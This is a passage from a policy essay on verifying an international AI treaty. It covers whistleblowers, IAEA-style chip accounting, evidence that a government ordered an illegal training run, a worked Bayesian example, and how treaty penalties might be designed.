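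### Spies and staff

People can reveal violations that meters and satellites miss. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, not counting those at Microsoft. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, power suppliers, finance staff and maintenance workers might also notice an illegal project. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods against covert projects. Both methods also need little new technology.

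Rewards may encourage staff to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in successful cases, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer at a laboratory that is deceiving its government could safely go to the police, who could protect the engineer and raid the building the same day. But if a minister is tolerating the violation, the police may tell the minister. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. The engineer often won't know whether a minister is involved, so a treaty needs to offer ways to report both at home and abroad.

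Leaders can also ask their own staff about violations. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, but the saxitoxin came to light only in 1975, after repeated requests from a later director. This is only one case, but it suggests that a single order may not be enough.

National intelligence agencies can work without the host state's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. They may also intercept an order to commit a violation, which would be much better evidence of who approved it than anything found in a data centre. But they may refuse to show the order to anyone.

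In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a new cruise missile. The treaty banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States seems to have had convincing evidence from test flights, but it never released this to Russia or the public. The two countries never agreed on the basic facts, and the treaty ended in 2019. A government accused over a laboratory it knew nothing about would need the evidence even more, because it could not investigate properly without it.

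### Nuclear accounts and whole-state evaluation

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear safeguards combine national accounts of nuclear material with a wider evaluation of each country. A nuclear facility lists the type, form, quantity and location of all its material, and the state reports this to the IAEA. The agency then checks whether the figures balance and match what its inspectors measure.

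The same arithmetic works for chips. If a company starts the year with 50,000, buys 20,000 and sells 5,000, it should have 65,000. If inspectors find 64,600, then 400 are missing. If those are H100s, someone could use them to exceed the post-training cap in about a week. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because an inspector can count them exactly.

National accounts are wrong if the facility lies and the government passes on the lie, as may have happened with South Korea's fuel assembly. The IAEA therefore compares a country's reports with what its own inspectors collect and with other information, such as scientific papers, news, commercial announcements and tips from other governments. It evaluates each country roughly once a year. A laboratory can falsify its accounts, but it has much less control over these other sources. In South Korea, particles in the inspectors' samples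 and information in open sources both pointed to work that the country had not declared.

An AI treaty body could copy some of this quickly. Krawec rates a database of public information about AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent. She rates compulsory hardware inventories as much less feasible for now, since no international body has the power to demand them.

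The IAEA's method is better at finding a violation than at working out who approved it, because its conclusions concern the state as a whole. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring every declared figure to carry the name of the official who supplied it and the official who checked it. If a figure proved false, investigators would know whom to interview first.

### Signs that the leaders gave the order

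*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using a host government's duty to report violations as a test of responsibility, since the government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do. Suspicion would fall on the laboratory involved, and also on the government if it had not reported the laboratory.

The test would be too harsh on a slow bureaucracy. News of OpenAI's Medicare breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Australian prime minister's office, and a suspicious foreign government could have mistaken the delay for concealment. The test could also be too lenient, because a government could order a run and then report the laboratory when it sensed inspectors were close. Investigators would need to look at other signs too.

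Large projects usually need approval from someone senior. Soviet leaders approved the germ programme, which had dozens of facilities, whereas three people at the CIA kept the saxitoxin and about fourteen scientists carried out the Korean enrichment. But the German army developed tanks and ran a secret base in the Soviet Union while its commander reportedly tried to hide the breaches from civilian ministers. A large project is therefore good evidence that somebody powerful was involved, but that person may be a general and not the head of government. A small project is weak evidence that the leaders are innocent, since a government that wanted to deny a training run could keep it small enough to blame on a junior manager.

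Investigators can learn more by tracing how the violation was funded. Libya paid Imhausen-Chemie for the poison gas plant, which is consistent with a company working for profit. But prosecutors also accused the firm's chief chemist of misrepresenting the project to obtain West German research money, so a government can fund a violation unknowingly. The German army likewise had hidden budgets, and Carl Severing had to insist on seeing them when he became a minister. It helps to know who signed for the money and what the applicant said it was for. A minister's signature on a special grant for a secret data centre would be strong evidence of approval, but a computing run that added slightly to a laboratory's usual electricity bill would leave no such record.

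Official secrecy is a poor guide by itself, because both the Soviet programme and the CIA's were highly classified. A better guide is whom the violators deceived. Prosecutors say the men in the Super Micro case used dummy servers to fool the company's own compliance staff, which would have been unnecessary if the company had approved the scheme. Similarly, a laboratory that shows false logs to its own government's auditors probably lacks that government's approval. However, a government could fake this sign by sending auditors who had not been told about the project. The Soviet Union similarly misled most of Biopreparat's own employees.

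The access a state allows after a violation is discovered is only loosely related to whether its leaders ordered the violation. The CIA told the White House and its overseers in Congress about the saxitoxin at once, while the Soviet and Russian military kept foreigners out of its laboratories for years. But the Soviet Union let American politicians visit the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though the defence minister had chosen its site. South Korea twice refused visits to the laser centre when, by its own account, it did not know about the enrichment. Pakistan kept investigators away from A. Q. Khan even though some of his sales were probably private business.

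Prosecution is harder to fake because a government has to give something up to do it. West Germany jailed the head of Imhausen-Chemie, whereas Boris Yeltsin left the officers who had run the germ programme in their posts. But a government may fail to prosecute only because the violator is popular or because the violation isn't a crime under its law. Prosecution is also slow. The Mannheim court reached its verdict in the Imhausen case more than a year after American newspapers exposed the plant. A government might even convict a scapegoat. An open trial in which the defendant can call ministers as witnesses would be much better evidence than China's private assurance that it had penalized an official over the ring magnets.

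A treaty can set up procedures in advance that make evidence of a violation clearer. Scher proposes that laboratories register sensitive research plans with inspectors before starting work. If forbidden research then took place, either the reviewers had made a mistake or someone had deliberately bypassed them. He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. Determined cheats would sign anyway, but investigators would then have the names of several people who had either lied or been deceived.

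### How far one sign should move an estimate

Suppose the treaty partners discover an illegal training run and think there is a 20 per cent chance that the host country's leaders ordered it. The government then keeps inspectors out for three weeks. The partners believe such a delay is 70 per cent likely if the leaders ordered the run and 30 per cent likely if they did not. The delay should therefore raise their estimate that the leaders ordered the run from 20 to about 37 per cent.

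In 1,000 such discoveries, the leaders would have ordered the run in 200, and 140 of those governments would delay access. Of the 800 governments whose leaders did not order it, 240 would also delay. Ordered runs would therefore account for 140 of the 380 delays, or about 37 per cent. A delay nearly doubles the estimated chance that the leaders ordered the run, from 20 per cent to 37 per cent, but partners who punished every government that delayed access would be wrong 63 per cent of the time in assuming its leaders had ordered the run.

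Prompt access would lower the estimate to just under 10 per cent. A hostile rival that started with an estimate of 50 per cent would raise it to 70 per cent after the same delay. Two governments with different starting estimates could therefore agree on the facts and on what delay usually means, but still disagree about whether to impose sanctions.

Further signs help only if they are independent. Suppose the government also refuses to prosecute. The partners think a refusal is 80 per cent likely if the leaders ordered the run and 40 per cent likely if they did not. If the two signs are independent, the partners' estimate of the chance that the leaders ordered it rises from 37 to 54 per cent. But a government may both delay access and refuse to prosecute because the laboratory's director is a national hero. If every government that delayed also refused to prosecute, the estimate would stay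 at 37 per cent. To get from 20 per cent to above 95 per cent, the partners would need six independent signs as strong as the delay.

Delay is better evidence that the leaders knew about the run than that they ordered it. Suppose that in 200 of the 800 cases without an order, the leaders tolerated the run and were just as likely to delay as leaders who had ordered it. Those 200 cases account for 140 of the 240 delays without an order, which leaves 100 among the other 600. The 380 delays then consist of 140 ordered runs, 140 tolerated runs and 100 runs that the leaders had either forbidden or not known about. A delay therefore raises the chance that the leaders at least knew about the run from 40 to 74 per cent. A treaty that punished leaders for knowing about a run would need less evidence than one that punished them only for ordering it.

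### Acting before the facts are clear

Some measures cannot wait until investigators know who gave the order. Daley warns that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The partners would first want the host government to stop the run, secure the chips, question the engineers and find every copy of the model, and an innocent government should want much the same.

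*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps that inspectors could take when the evidence is ambiguous. They could ask for an explanation, investigate the suspect site closely, use more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows, and in extreme cases demand a temporary shutdown of some or all of the country's AI clusters. A shutdown would be expensive, but it could be imposed without anyone deciding what the leaders had known. Treaty partners could also impose a partial penalty, so a country could not gain from a series of small, doubtful violations.

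Wasil and colleagues suggest that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a weaker response than an illegal training run. A treaty could match the response to the seriousness of the violation whether or not the leaders were involved.

### Choosing a penalty

The simplest rule is to penalise the state equally whatever its leaders knew. Nobody then has to prove who gave the order, and a government gains nothing by staying ignorant. But the parties could lose a valuable treaty over an act that no leader wanted. In the earlier example of 40 organisations, outsiders would find at least one violation in about one year in three. If every discovery ended the treaty, it would last about three years on average, even if the government were sincere.

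A uniform penalty also discourages confession. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that the penalty is 200 and outsiders detect half of all violations. A government that discovers a hidden run at home faces a penalty of 200 if it reports the run, but only 100 on average if it stays silent. It has a selfish reason to report only if the treaty reduces the penalty for a reported violation to less than 100. If outsiders detect just 5 per cent of violations, the average penalty for staying silent is 10, and the treaty would have to reduce the penalty for a reported violation by more than 95 per cent.

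A complete exemption for leaders who didn't know about a violation would reward governments for not checking their laboratories. Lighter treatment for governments that disclose a violation, open the site and prosecute the people responsible would avoid this, because a government that never checks has nothing to disclose. The IAEA's board treated South Korea in a similar way.

A guilty government can use the same discount. It could order a run and, if foreigners discovered it, open the laboratory and put the director on trial. If cooperation after discovery cut the penalty from 200 to 50, ordering a run would carry an expected penalty of only 25. If it cut the penalty to 150, the expected penalty would be 75, and the government would still save 50 by letting the inspectors in. The treaty could reserve the largest discount for governments that report a violation before anyone asks about it.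 To qualify, a government that had ordered the run would then usually have to give up the project.

The partners could instead punish only the company or agency that broke the rules. They would not have to prove what the leaders knew, and the host government could stay in the treaty without humiliation. This works best against a company that depends on foreign customers or suppliers, because losing them could cost more than the illegal model was worth. It works badly against an army unit or an intelligence agency, which sells nothing abroad. A company can also evade sanctions, as Karl Lee did by trading through front companies for years after the United States sanctioned his firm.

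If only the violator is punished, leaders can cheat safely. They can let a company do the forbidden work, deny any involvement, and quietly compensate the company for any sanctions. American sanctions on individual Chinese companies, for example, gave Beijing little reason to restrain those companies.

A treaty can combine these rules, since their weaknesses differ. It could require every violator to pay, and require the state to pay a modest amount for any violation on its territory and much more if the government hid the violation or obstructed the investigation. The larger penalty would then depend on the government's conduct after discovery, which inspectors can observe, rather than on what a president knew months earlier. Some governments that didn't order the violation would still pay the larger penalty because they shielded the violator for other reasons, but they could avoid it by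 cooperating with inspectors.

The partners also have to decide whether to demand a confession. In the cruise missile dispute, Podvig and Woolf write, the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation, even if it had been inadvertent, before the two sides worked on a solution. Russia refused. The two countries had been more flexible in the 2000s, when Russia put several warheads on a missile that a different treaty allowed to carry only one. They agreed to treat it as a new type of missile, which inspectors would recognize by a red box attached to its container. A government embarrassed by one of its laboratories might similarly accept inspectors, a shutdown and a fine more readily if the treaty did not also require it to admit cheating.
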